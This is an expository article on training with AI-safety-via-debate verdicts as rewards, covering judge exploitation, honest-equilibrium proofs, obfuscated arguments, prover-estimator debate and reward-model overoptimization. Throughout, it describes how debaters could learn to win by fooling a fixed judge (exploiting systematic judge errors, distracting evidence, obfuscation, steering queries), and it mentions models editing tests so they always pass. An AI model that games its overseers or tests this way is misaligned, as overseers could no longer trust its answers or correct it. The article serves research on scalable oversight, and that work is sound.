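# Judge overoptimization when debate verdicts are used as a training reward

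## How a debate verdict becomes a training reward

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a language model, and the judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method is part of what is now called scalable oversight, the search for ways to accurately supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

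The 2018 proposal uses debate to train models, not just to answer questions. The verdict becomes a number, and reinforcement learning uses it to adjust both debaters so that they produce more of whatever earned a high number. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for analyzing the game between two debaters with a known judge while largely ignoring how a model would learn to play it.

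A judge's mistaken verdict in a single debate produces one wrong answer, but in training it also rewards the winning debater. If debaters can cause the same mistake again, they have a reason to learn how. Winning verdicts through the judge's errors rather than by being right is called judge exploitation, or "judge hacking" in much of the literature. Overoptimization is training past the point where quality starts to fall as the reward rises.

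### One training step

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. Their basic version is easy to follow because it has only two turns.

1. The proposer receives a question, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique.
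3. The judge, a weaker language model, reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct.
4. The judge repeats step 3 eight times independently. The share of votes for the proposer is the proposer's reward, and the critic gets the rest.
5. The training algorithm updates the debaters' weights. The judge's weights stay as they were.

If $v_k$ is 1 when the judge's $k$-th vote accepts the answer and 0 when it rejects it, the proposer's reward over $K$ votes is

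$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k,$$

and the critic's is $1-r$. Six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. (Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game. Subtracting one half from each reward would produce exactly that, and would change nobody's incentives.) Averaging over eight votes smooths out the judge's random wavering. It does nothing about an error the judge makes every time, since all eight votes then fall the same way.

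To give the update in step 5 something to compare, Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of the debate at random, hold everything before it fixed, and have the model write several alternative versions of that turn. The debate then continues from each alternative to a separate verdict. If the chosen turn is the solution, the update compares solutions by how well they did with the judge after a critique; if it is the critique, the update compares attacks on the same solution. Their algorithm is proprietary, but a common rule in reinforcement learning is to subtract the group's average reward from each alternative's reward and shift the model's weights toward those with above-average rewards. Whether the answer is true can affect this calculation only through the verdict.

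Usually a single model plays both roles under different prompts. In the two-turn version, roughly half of each batch trains it as proposer and half as critic, and both halves update the same weights. This is self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. Irving and colleagues expected it to supply a natural curriculum, because as one side improves, the other faces a harder task and has to improve too. Longer versions of the game add turns, such as a rebuttal by the proposer, which earns the same reward as the solution it defends.

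The judge gets no such curriculum. In a small experiment with images of digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance and then kept it fixed. They reasoned that training the judge and debaters together would assume knowledge of the truth, which debate is meant to do without.

### Assigned sides and chosen answers

Debates differ in who decides what each debater argues for, and the difference changes what training can improve.

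In the assigned format, the experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers and gives each debater one to defend, so one debater always argues for a wrong answer. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes training of this kind, in which each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its assigned answer. The format is useful for studying judges because the experimenter can count how often the correct answer wins. But it does not produce a model that gives better answers, because the debaters never choose which answer to defend.

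In the format that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the proposer argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent is assigned the other answer. They consider this closer to how developers would use debate in training. In the mathematics debates, the proposer writes a solution from scratch, and the critic defends no answer of its own.

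Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to be free to choose their answers, even the same one. They headed this feature "No one is forced to lie" and considered it a safety advantage that no player is rewarded for fooling the judge. Setting the critic's reward to $1-r$ gives up that advantage for the critic, because when the proposer's answer is right, the critic can increase its reward only by getting that answer rejected.

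The Google DeepMind team openly accepts this because, at deployment, it keeps only the proposer's first response and discards the rest of the debate, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, though a prosecutor might be the better comparison, since the critic always argues for rejection. They say the critic may lie without the protocol having failed, so long as the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned. Irving and colleagues likewise meant the finished system to stop once it has stated its answer. On this view, the critic is only a training aid, and experiments are needed to test whether a bad critic can still train the proposer to give good answers.

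### Why use a judge, and what to compare it with

A developer has less need of a judge when a program can check the answer. The program produces a verifiable reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct one, or by running the model's code against tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts such rewards among the core drivers of recent progress in AI. But models can exploit these rewards too, and in slightly misconfigured programming environments they often edit the tests to always pass.

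Much of what developers want from models can't be checked against an answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton list writing quality, open-ended research, and code that is maintainable and also passes its tests. People could in principle score such work, but one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and training needs scores quickly, so another model has to do the scoring.

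One option is to train a reward model on a sample of human judgments to predict how people would score new outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) commonly works this way, and Irving and colleagues expected a similar model to replace human judges in most debates. Another option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge, which makes the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In both cases, the model that provides the reward is a proxy for what the developer wants.

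Three comparisons recur in the research on debate:

- The single-player baseline removes the critic. The proposer answers, the judge reads the answer alone, and the verdict is the reward. Any benefit of debate has to show up as an improvement on this.
- Training on a verifiable reward, where correct answers happen to exist, gives an approximate upper bound. This is why so many debate experiments use mathematics. Kenton and colleagues withheld the correct answers from debate training and used them only to measure what the training had done.
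- Consultancy is a protocol in which one model argues for an answer to a judge who may ask it questions, with no opponent present. In its usual form the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. Assigning the consultant a side imitates a situation in which feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model argues equally hard for either. It also makes consultancy rather easy for debate to outperform, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024. When the consultant may pick its own answer, the protocol comes close to the single-player baseline and to ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer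 is already in the position of the judge in a consultancy.

### The hope and the worry

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds better until the first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to know any of this beforehand, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other left out. If refuting a lie really is easier than lying, a debater who lies should expect to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the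 truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can find such an equilibrium and stay near it. They presented this honest-equilibrium claim as an empirical matter that might hold for some judges and tasks and fail for others.

Training reinforces whatever moves the verdict. That could be exposing a lie, but it could also be a confident tone, an accusation that the judge cannot check, or an appeal to something the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues identified the last of these as belief bias, and did not claim to know whether human judges can withstand it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. A critic may help prevent this by showing the judge how the proposer is exploiting those flaws. But the critic trains against the same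 fixed judge, and can learn the judge's weaknesses as well as the proposer can. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

### Measuring whether verdicts follow the truth

To tell the hope from the worry in an actual training run, one has to keep apart some quantities that all sound like success. Lechner and colleagues write two of them down. Over $T$ rounds, let $\hat y_t$ be the proposer's answer to question $t$, $\tilde y_t$ the answer the judge ends up endorsing, and $y_t$ the true answer. Then

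$$L=\#\{t:\tilde y_t\neq\hat y_t\}, \qquad M=\#\{t:\hat y_t\neq y_t\},$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of rounds that meet the condition. The first number counts the debates the proposer loses, and the second counts the questions it gets wrong. Debate training pushes down the first. The developer cares about the second.

A yes-or-no verdict on an answer has four possible outcomes. The judge can accept a right answer (a true positive, TP), reject a wrong one (a true negative, TN), accept a wrong one (a false positive, FP), or reject a right one (a false negative, FN). Proposer accuracy is the share of answers that are right, $(TP+FN)/N$ for $N$ answers. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, $(TP+TN)/N$. The two can move in opposite directions, and a headline claim that debate "improves accuracy" may refer to either.

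The average reward is the share of answers the judge accepts, $(TP+FP)/N$. It exceeds proposer accuracy by $(FP-FN)/N$, the surplus of false acceptances over false rejections as a share of all answers. A judge who makes many errors of both kinds can therefore produce a reward that looks perfectly calibrated.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* treats false acceptance as the more serious error in training, because rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. False rejection also does harm, because if the judge rejects every alternative in a group, including the correct ones, the rewards are all equal and the proposer learns nothing from them.

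A single number that responds to both errors is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With $R$ for the average reward and $A$ for proposer accuracy, both written as fractions between 0 and 1,

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP/N-R\,A}{\sqrt{R(1-R)\,A(1-A)}}.$$

The product $R\,A$ is the share of answers that would be both right and accepted if the verdicts were independent of the truth. The numerator is how far the judge's actual share exceeds that, and the denominator puts the difference on a fixed scale.

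The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, through 0, where the verdicts are no better than guessing, to 1, where every verdict is right. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories. Accuracy is a less demanding measure. If 65 answers in 100 are right, a judge who accepts everything unread has an accuracy of 65%. That judge's MCC has a zero denominator, and the review *TRIAGE* warns that the coefficient may be undefined when two of the four counts are zero.

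The following invented figures show a judge's verdicts on 100 answers early in a training run and on another 100 late in the run.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 15 | 40 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 20 | 4 |
| Average reward | 75% | 95% |
| Proposer accuracy | 65% | 56% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 59% |
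| MCC | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The early MCC is $(0.60-0.75\cdot0.65)/\sqrt{0.75\cdot0.25\cdot0.65\cdot0.35}$, or about 0.54. The late MCC is $(0.55-0.95\cdot0.56)/\sqrt{0.95\cdot0.05\cdot0.56\cdot0.44}$, or about 0.17. Reward rose by 20 points while the proposer got worse at the task. Nearly all of the change comes from false acceptances. The judge passed 15 of 35 wrong answers early on and 40 of 44 later.

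The MCC fell because the judge is more likely to accept wrong answers in the late batch. The larger number of wrong answers does not fully explain the drop, since the MCC would still have been about 0.54 if the judge had kept its early error rates on that batch. The judge's weights are frozen, so the change is in the answers.

This is the pattern to look for in the experiments. The MCC also falls when a critic learns to get right answers rejected, though this lowers the proposer's reward. Kenton and colleagues chose the coefficient partly because it detects both kinds of exploitation, and they define reward hacking in their experiments as a decline in the judge's MCC over training. They could compute it only because their problems had known answers. On the tasks for which developers would want a judge, they would see the reward climb from 75% to 95% but have no correct answers to compare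 with the verdicts.

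## What the honest-equilibrium argument assumes about the judge

A developer who has no correct answers to check the verdicts against can't measure whether debate training is working, and has to rely on an argument that it will work. The honest-equilibrium argument of Irving and colleagues depends on the judge most in its claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a refutation succeeds only if the judge accepts it.

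### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues support that claim with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The debaters may have unlimited computing power.

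Working alone, $H$ can answer the questions in the class P. If a debater may hand it evidence $x$, such as the solution to a puzzle, $H$ only has to check that evidence, and the questions within reach form the larger class NP. An opponent extends the reach further. The proposer now needs a statement $x$ that holds up against every reply $y$ the critic could make:

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

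Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is only two sentences long because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula.

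Their example is counting the primes below some enormous number. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the critic points to that half. The proposer splits it again, and the debate continues until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality. One short path through a huge tree of possible arguments can therefore settle the question, provided the critic knows where the lie is and the judge decides the last step correctly.

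The theorem does not allow for mistakes by the judge, because it defines the right answer by the formula built from $H$. Suppose a judge's only error is believing that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. There are 25 primes below 100, but the proposer claims 26. The critic traces the extra prime through the ranges 50–99, 75–99, 88–99, 88–93 and 91–93 to 91. The judge calls it prime, and the proposer wins. An honest proposer who said 25 would have lost, because the critic could have steered the debate to 91, where the judge would have ruled against the proposer. With this judge, 26 is the winning answer, and stronger debaters will find it more reliably.

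In a freer debate the critic could add that 7 × 13 = 91, and most judges would change their minds. Irving and colleagues worried about the judges who wouldn't. If a debater opens with something false that the judge already believes, the refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. A debate that follows a single path has little room to establish those premises too. Irving and colleagues expected a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but didn't know whether people are above it. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, or identifying and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also expected debaters to learn to influence the judge's biases, which helps only if reducing a bias is easier than amplifying it.

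A judge may also have to rule on things they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. A person can sometimes check the logic of such a step without knowing the terms, but it is an empirical question whether people do so reliably, or would notice when a statement only looks logical. Irving and colleagues would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but think successful lies could be disastrous.

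No real system plays optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near equilibrium would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they called this "far from a solid argument." They thought that behavior near equilibrium would depend critically on the judge, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with a flaw pointed out in the other side's. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to refute lies, and then whichever one returns to lying wins for a while.

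### Debates in which nobody can lie

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model simple enough that they could prove when the honest answer wins. The world is a list of features, and the question is about a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, up to $N$ each. The judge could verify any feature, so debaters would gain nothing by lying about one, and the model leaves such lies out. The judge starts with a prior (a probability for every way the world might be), updates it on what the debaters reveal, and then estimates the quantity. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate gets the higher reward.

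Under these rules, the best answer is one that matches what the judge will believe at the end. That answer is true if the question depends on at most $N$ features, because an honest debater can then reveal them all without help. With $N+1$ relevant features, it is no longer guaranteed to be true, and the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that go badly:

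- *Unfair questions* take more work to argue on one side. If the true answer is "yes, all twenty conditions hold," the honest debater has to show all twenty, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.
- *Unstable debates* stay undecided until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of features are switched on, each one revealed could still be overturned by the next. The debaters' best answer may then be one half, which is always wrong.
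- *Distracting evidence* raises a problem that looks serious and takes the other side one or more turns to explain away. A debater can do this repeatedly until the judge's patience runs out.

Distracting evidence works much like a spurious critique, except that every statement in it is true.

All this assumes a nearly ideal judge, who has the correct prior and calculates perfectly. The judge's weaknesses are that it has limited patience and doesn't account for debaters choosing which features to reveal. Kovařík and Carey also propose studying a judge with a biased prior. They only sketch this extension, but suggest that failures confined to worst-case worlds in their model might then become the norm.

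Their formulas already show when such a bias would matter. If the debaters can reveal every feature the answer depends on, the bias disappears, since those features fix the answer whatever the judge believed before. It does not disappear when the features are only evidence for something the judge never sees directly. Kovařík and Carey treat independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car, as adding up on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true):

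$$\beta_{\text{final}} = p_0 + \mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow} - \mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the judge's belief before the debate, and the other terms are the strength of the best evidence on each side. A judge who starts out wrong by some amount on this scale ends up wrong by the same amount. Suppose the correct starting point is even odds ($p_0=0$) and the evidence favors the claim by 2. The judge should then conclude that the claim has an 88% probability of being true. A judge who starts at −3 arrives at 27% instead, and two skilled debaters who know their judge will both answer 27%.

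Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of speaking. If the rewards change much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This test would help with unstable debates. But when the effects of the evidence simply add together, the order makes no difference, so the biased judge in the example would pass.

### Flaws that no debater can find

The prime-counting debate also requires the critic to know which half of the range contains the lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can fail, using an example credited to Barnes (2020). The example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. The proposer claims that the number is prime,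 divides all the smaller candidate factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong somewhere, but the critic can only guess where and will almost certainly challenge a range in which the claim is true.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Such arguments came up in earlier experiments with human debaters without anyone planning them.

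Judge exploitation is a different failure from obfuscation. A judge shown a factor of the large number could check it by division and decide correctly, but nobody can produce one. In the dispute over 91, the critic shows the judge the flaw, and the judge still decides wrongly. Both failures end with the judge accepting a false answer, so counting right and wrong verdicts can't distinguish them. Someone would have to read the debates to see whether the flaw came up. Better rules can remove the incentive to obfuscate, but they do little for a judge who sees a flaw and ignores it, or who rejects a right answer over a flaw that doesn't exist.

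### Rewarding the critic for well-placed doubt

Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is an attempt at such rules. The critic only has to express reasonable doubt about where the flaw might be, and no longer has to find it.

1. The proposer (their "prover") answers the question and splits the argument into $q$ subclaims.
2. The critic (their "estimator") assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
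3. The proposer picks one subclaim to examine further and states whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The proposer splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats for $d$ levels. At the bottom, a human judgment decides.

At each level, the proposer earns a reward for correctly predicting how the critic's new estimates will differ from the old one. At the bottom level, the old estimate is compared with the human judgment instead. If the proposer obfuscates, one of the $q$ subclaims is false and neither side knows which, so the critic gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. The proposer will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the critic is off by only $1/q$. If the proposer obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about $1/q^2$. The proposer then earns almost nothing, because the reward is proportional to the error.

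However, a critic can also defeat a sound argument by doubting every part of it slightly. An honest proposer therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims have limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion should be wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, $\rho$ is 4 for the claim that most of them did. For a chain of $q$ claims that must all be true, $\rho$ is $q$. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't reward falsehood.

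The result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the proposer, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest proposer there is a critic with only moderately more computing power that keeps the proposer's average payoff low. Their proof constructs this critic with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that the critic exists but not how training would find it.

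The guarantee also covers debaters who are only close to equilibrium. Let $u = 1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, the least that an honest proposer with a stable argument earns on average, and let $p$ be the share of questions a given proposer answers correctly. Against a good critic, that proposer earns at most $pu+\eta$, where $\eta$ is an allowance for the critic's limited computing power. A second allowance, $\alpha$, is how far each debater may fall short of the best available payoff. The theorem sets $\eta=\epsilon u$ and requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\epsilon u$. It also requires that the proposer can answer all the subclaims, and that the argument is stable, each on all but a share $\epsilon u$ of questions. Then

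$$p > 1-5\epsilon.$$

A rough calculation shows where the factor of five comes from. The proposer's payoff can't exceed $pu+\eta+\alpha$, since the critic may fall short of the best reply by $\alpha$. It also can't be much below $u-2\epsilon u-\alpha$, where $2\epsilon u$ covers the questions with no usable argument, or the proposer would do better by switching to honesty. Combining these bounds and dividing by $u$ shows that $p$ is at least about $1-5\epsilon$.

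With $\rho=4$, three levels and $\epsilon=0.01$, the proposer answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But $u$ is then only 1/256, so each debater has to come within 0.00004 of the best possible average payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gives Irving and colleagues' hope about behavior near equilibrium a precise form, though "near" turns out to be very near indeed. (The guarantee itself needed repair. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

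Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a box that returns an answer to any query. They count its answers as the truth, so "correctly" here means in agreement with the oracle. If the oracle answers that 91 is prime, a critic should assign a high probability to 91 being prime, because the final reward depends on agreeing with the oracle.

### Making honesty the best reply to anything

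*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* builds on prover-estimator debate with a new protocol that covers the same class of problems and offers a stronger guarantee. Honesty becomes a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, so the critic no longer needs a reply tailored to a particular proposer. The guarantee also applies to every question rather than only on average.

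The proposer again splits the claim, this time stating an answer to each subclaim. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit $\rho$, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic uses the same calculation to set the probability that each subclaim is examined next. Suppose the proposer says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, and in truth no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers counted as supportive must then be misreported, so the critic can pick one of them at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported paper, without knowing in advance which ones they are. A proposer who relied on 50 papers out of 99 would lose for excessive sensitivity, since a single error would overturn the majority.

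One run of the debate over $d$ levels catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64. At that rate, a 99% chance of catching the false answer would require about 293 runs. The paper includes a proof that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgment is through answers to queries.

The stronger equilibrium assumes at least as much about the judge. The human is still an oracle whose answer settles the last subclaim by definition. People must also be able to verify that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the original claim. A judge who is easily impressed by an irrelevant breakdown would fail at this check, before reaching the last subclaim.

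### When the judge can check nothing

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result for a judge who reasons perfectly. Two debaters must defend opposite answers, and each is rewarded only if the judge picks its side. The paper treats this as a cheap-talk game, in which messages affect rewards only through the judge's verdict. That verdict depends only on what the judge already knew and what the debaters say, so the truth has no separate effect on a debater's reward. There is therefore an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the debaters say the same things whether their side is right or wrong. In this equilibrium, the judge learns nothing from the debate and makes as many errors as it would without one.

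This is a worst case, as Chen and colleagues say. The same game can have other equilibria in which the messages are informative. The researchers accept that some experiments have found competitive debate helpful, but they deny that competition alone guarantees a benefit.

The result depends on a message working equally well whether it is true or false. This assumption fails as soon as the judge can check a claim. "91 = 7 × 13" and "97 = 7 × 13" are equally easy to say, but a judge who can multiply will accept only the first. A debater arguing for the truth then has a message that its opponent can't match, and gains by sending it instead of babbling. Irving and colleagues relied on this from the start, noting that debaters can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

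Assuming an ideal judge also makes debate look less useful than it may be. An ideal judge has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the available information, so a debater can't help by pointing out a step the judge missed. Real judges often miss steps, and much of the hope for debate is that it will correct this. But real judges also can't always ignore empty talk, as an ideal judge can. When Chen and colleagues had models debate whether another model's answer contained an error, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger debater working alone for four of six pairs. An ideal judge could have avoided that loss by disregarding the debate.

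The babbling result therefore applies best to the parts of a debate that the judge can't check, such as a reported calculation too long to repeat. A judge who can check half of the important steps is between cheap talk and the setting of the PSPACE theorem. Mathematics debates judged by a weaker model seem closer to this middle case than to either extreme.

### Which step a fallible judge breaks

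Buhl and colleagues show what else the argument would need before a developer could rely on it. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. Close to equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
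3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

If the judge has exploitable errors, claim 2 fails. Claim 1 can still be true, because debaters who have learned exactly which falsehoods the judge accepts may be playing optimally. Evidence that training has converged therefore doesn't show that the debaters are honest. What Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees are meant to show that a model isn't deliberately passing up rewards. These don't show honesty either, because a model that passes up no rewards also takes the ones available for fooling the judge.

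This problem also weakens the remaining claims. Continued training would use the same kind of judgment and keep reinforcing the same errors. Claim 4 depends on mistakes being few and of limited consequence, but claim 2 no longer establishes a low enough error rate.

Buhl and colleagues explicitly assume that human input, or a simulation of it, rewards correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries." These are the queries that trained debaters bring to the judge, and they may differ greatly from a sample that a developer collects in advance. Partly for this reason, they restrict the sketch to technical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and exclude value judgments. Even so, they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines.

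### Errors that average out and errors that don't

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose a judge gets each query wrong with the same small probability $e$. Stability limits the damage, because each level of the argument multiplies the error probability by at most $\rho$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the answer implied by the judge's decisions is wrong with probability at most $64e$. If the judge errs once in 10,000 queries, this bound is 0.64%.

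Repeating the judgment of each final step can remove random errors, but in the protocol with dominant strategies, repeating the whole debate makes them worse if one lost run is enough to reject an answer. A judge who errs at random on 1% of final steps has about a 95% chance of rejecting an honest proposer at least once in 293 runs. Taking a majority vote of five such judges on each final step lowers that chance to about 0.3%, if their errors are independent.

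Majority voting doesn't help when all five judges believe that 91 is prime. A systematic error recurs on every query of the same kind, so adding votes only makes the wrong verdict more certain. The $64e$ bound doesn't help either, because it requires a small chance of error on every query, and here the chance is close to 1 on some queries. The proposer also influences which queries reach the judge, because it chooses how to split the argument. Training will favor splits that lead to queries the judge consistently gets wrong, even if such queries are rare in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protocols that reduce systematic human error to future work.

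The 2018 proposal's experiment with images of digits gives a small example of how debate can concentrate a judge's mistakes. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and Irving and colleagues found its mistakes spread somewhat randomly over the digits. They then had an honest player and a liar take turns choosing the pixels, using a search program with full access to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. Debate helped this judge a great deal, but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

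Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably to blame. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. When they also let the liar change its claimed digit during the game, the honest player's share of wins fell from 88.9% to 74.4%, with the same judge and six pixels.

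## Why optimizing against a fixed judge fails, and what an opponent changes

The liar in the digit experiment used a search program to find the judge's weak spots. In training, the optimization does this searching, and more optimization means a more thorough search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimization against a reward model increases. Their experiments had no debates or critic, so their curves describe the single-player baseline that a critic is supposed to improve on.

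### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimization takes many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and optimized a language model against a proxy. The gold model could score the results at any point, so they could compare the proxy reward with the true reward throughout optimization.

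They measured optimization by how far the language model had moved from where it started. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the optimized model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

the average, over what the optimized model now writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. A KL of 4 corresponds to outputs that are typically about $e^4\approx55$ times likelier than before. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

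Best-of-N sampling changes no weights, but it still changes which outputs come out, and its KL has an exact formula. Rank the original model's outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of $n$ samples lands at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives

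$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With the starting model's true reward set to zero, these two curves fitted the measurements:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast true reward rises at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Take $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-N:

| Samples $n$ | Distance $d$ | True reward |
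|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

True reward peaks at $d=2$, or about best-of-147, and the gain is gone at $d=4$, while the proxy score rises throughout. Nobody would draw the 24 million samples per question needed to reach $d=4$, but the decline starts at a sample count that is practical to use. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and found that it still fitted when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$.

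With the same two coefficients (used for simplicity, although the fitted values differ by method), the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a much larger distance, $d=e^3\approx20$, and returns to zero at $d=e^4\approx55$. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. It uses far more KL than best-of-N to reach a given proxy score, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

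Random error alone can't produce the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, however hard one optimizes, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

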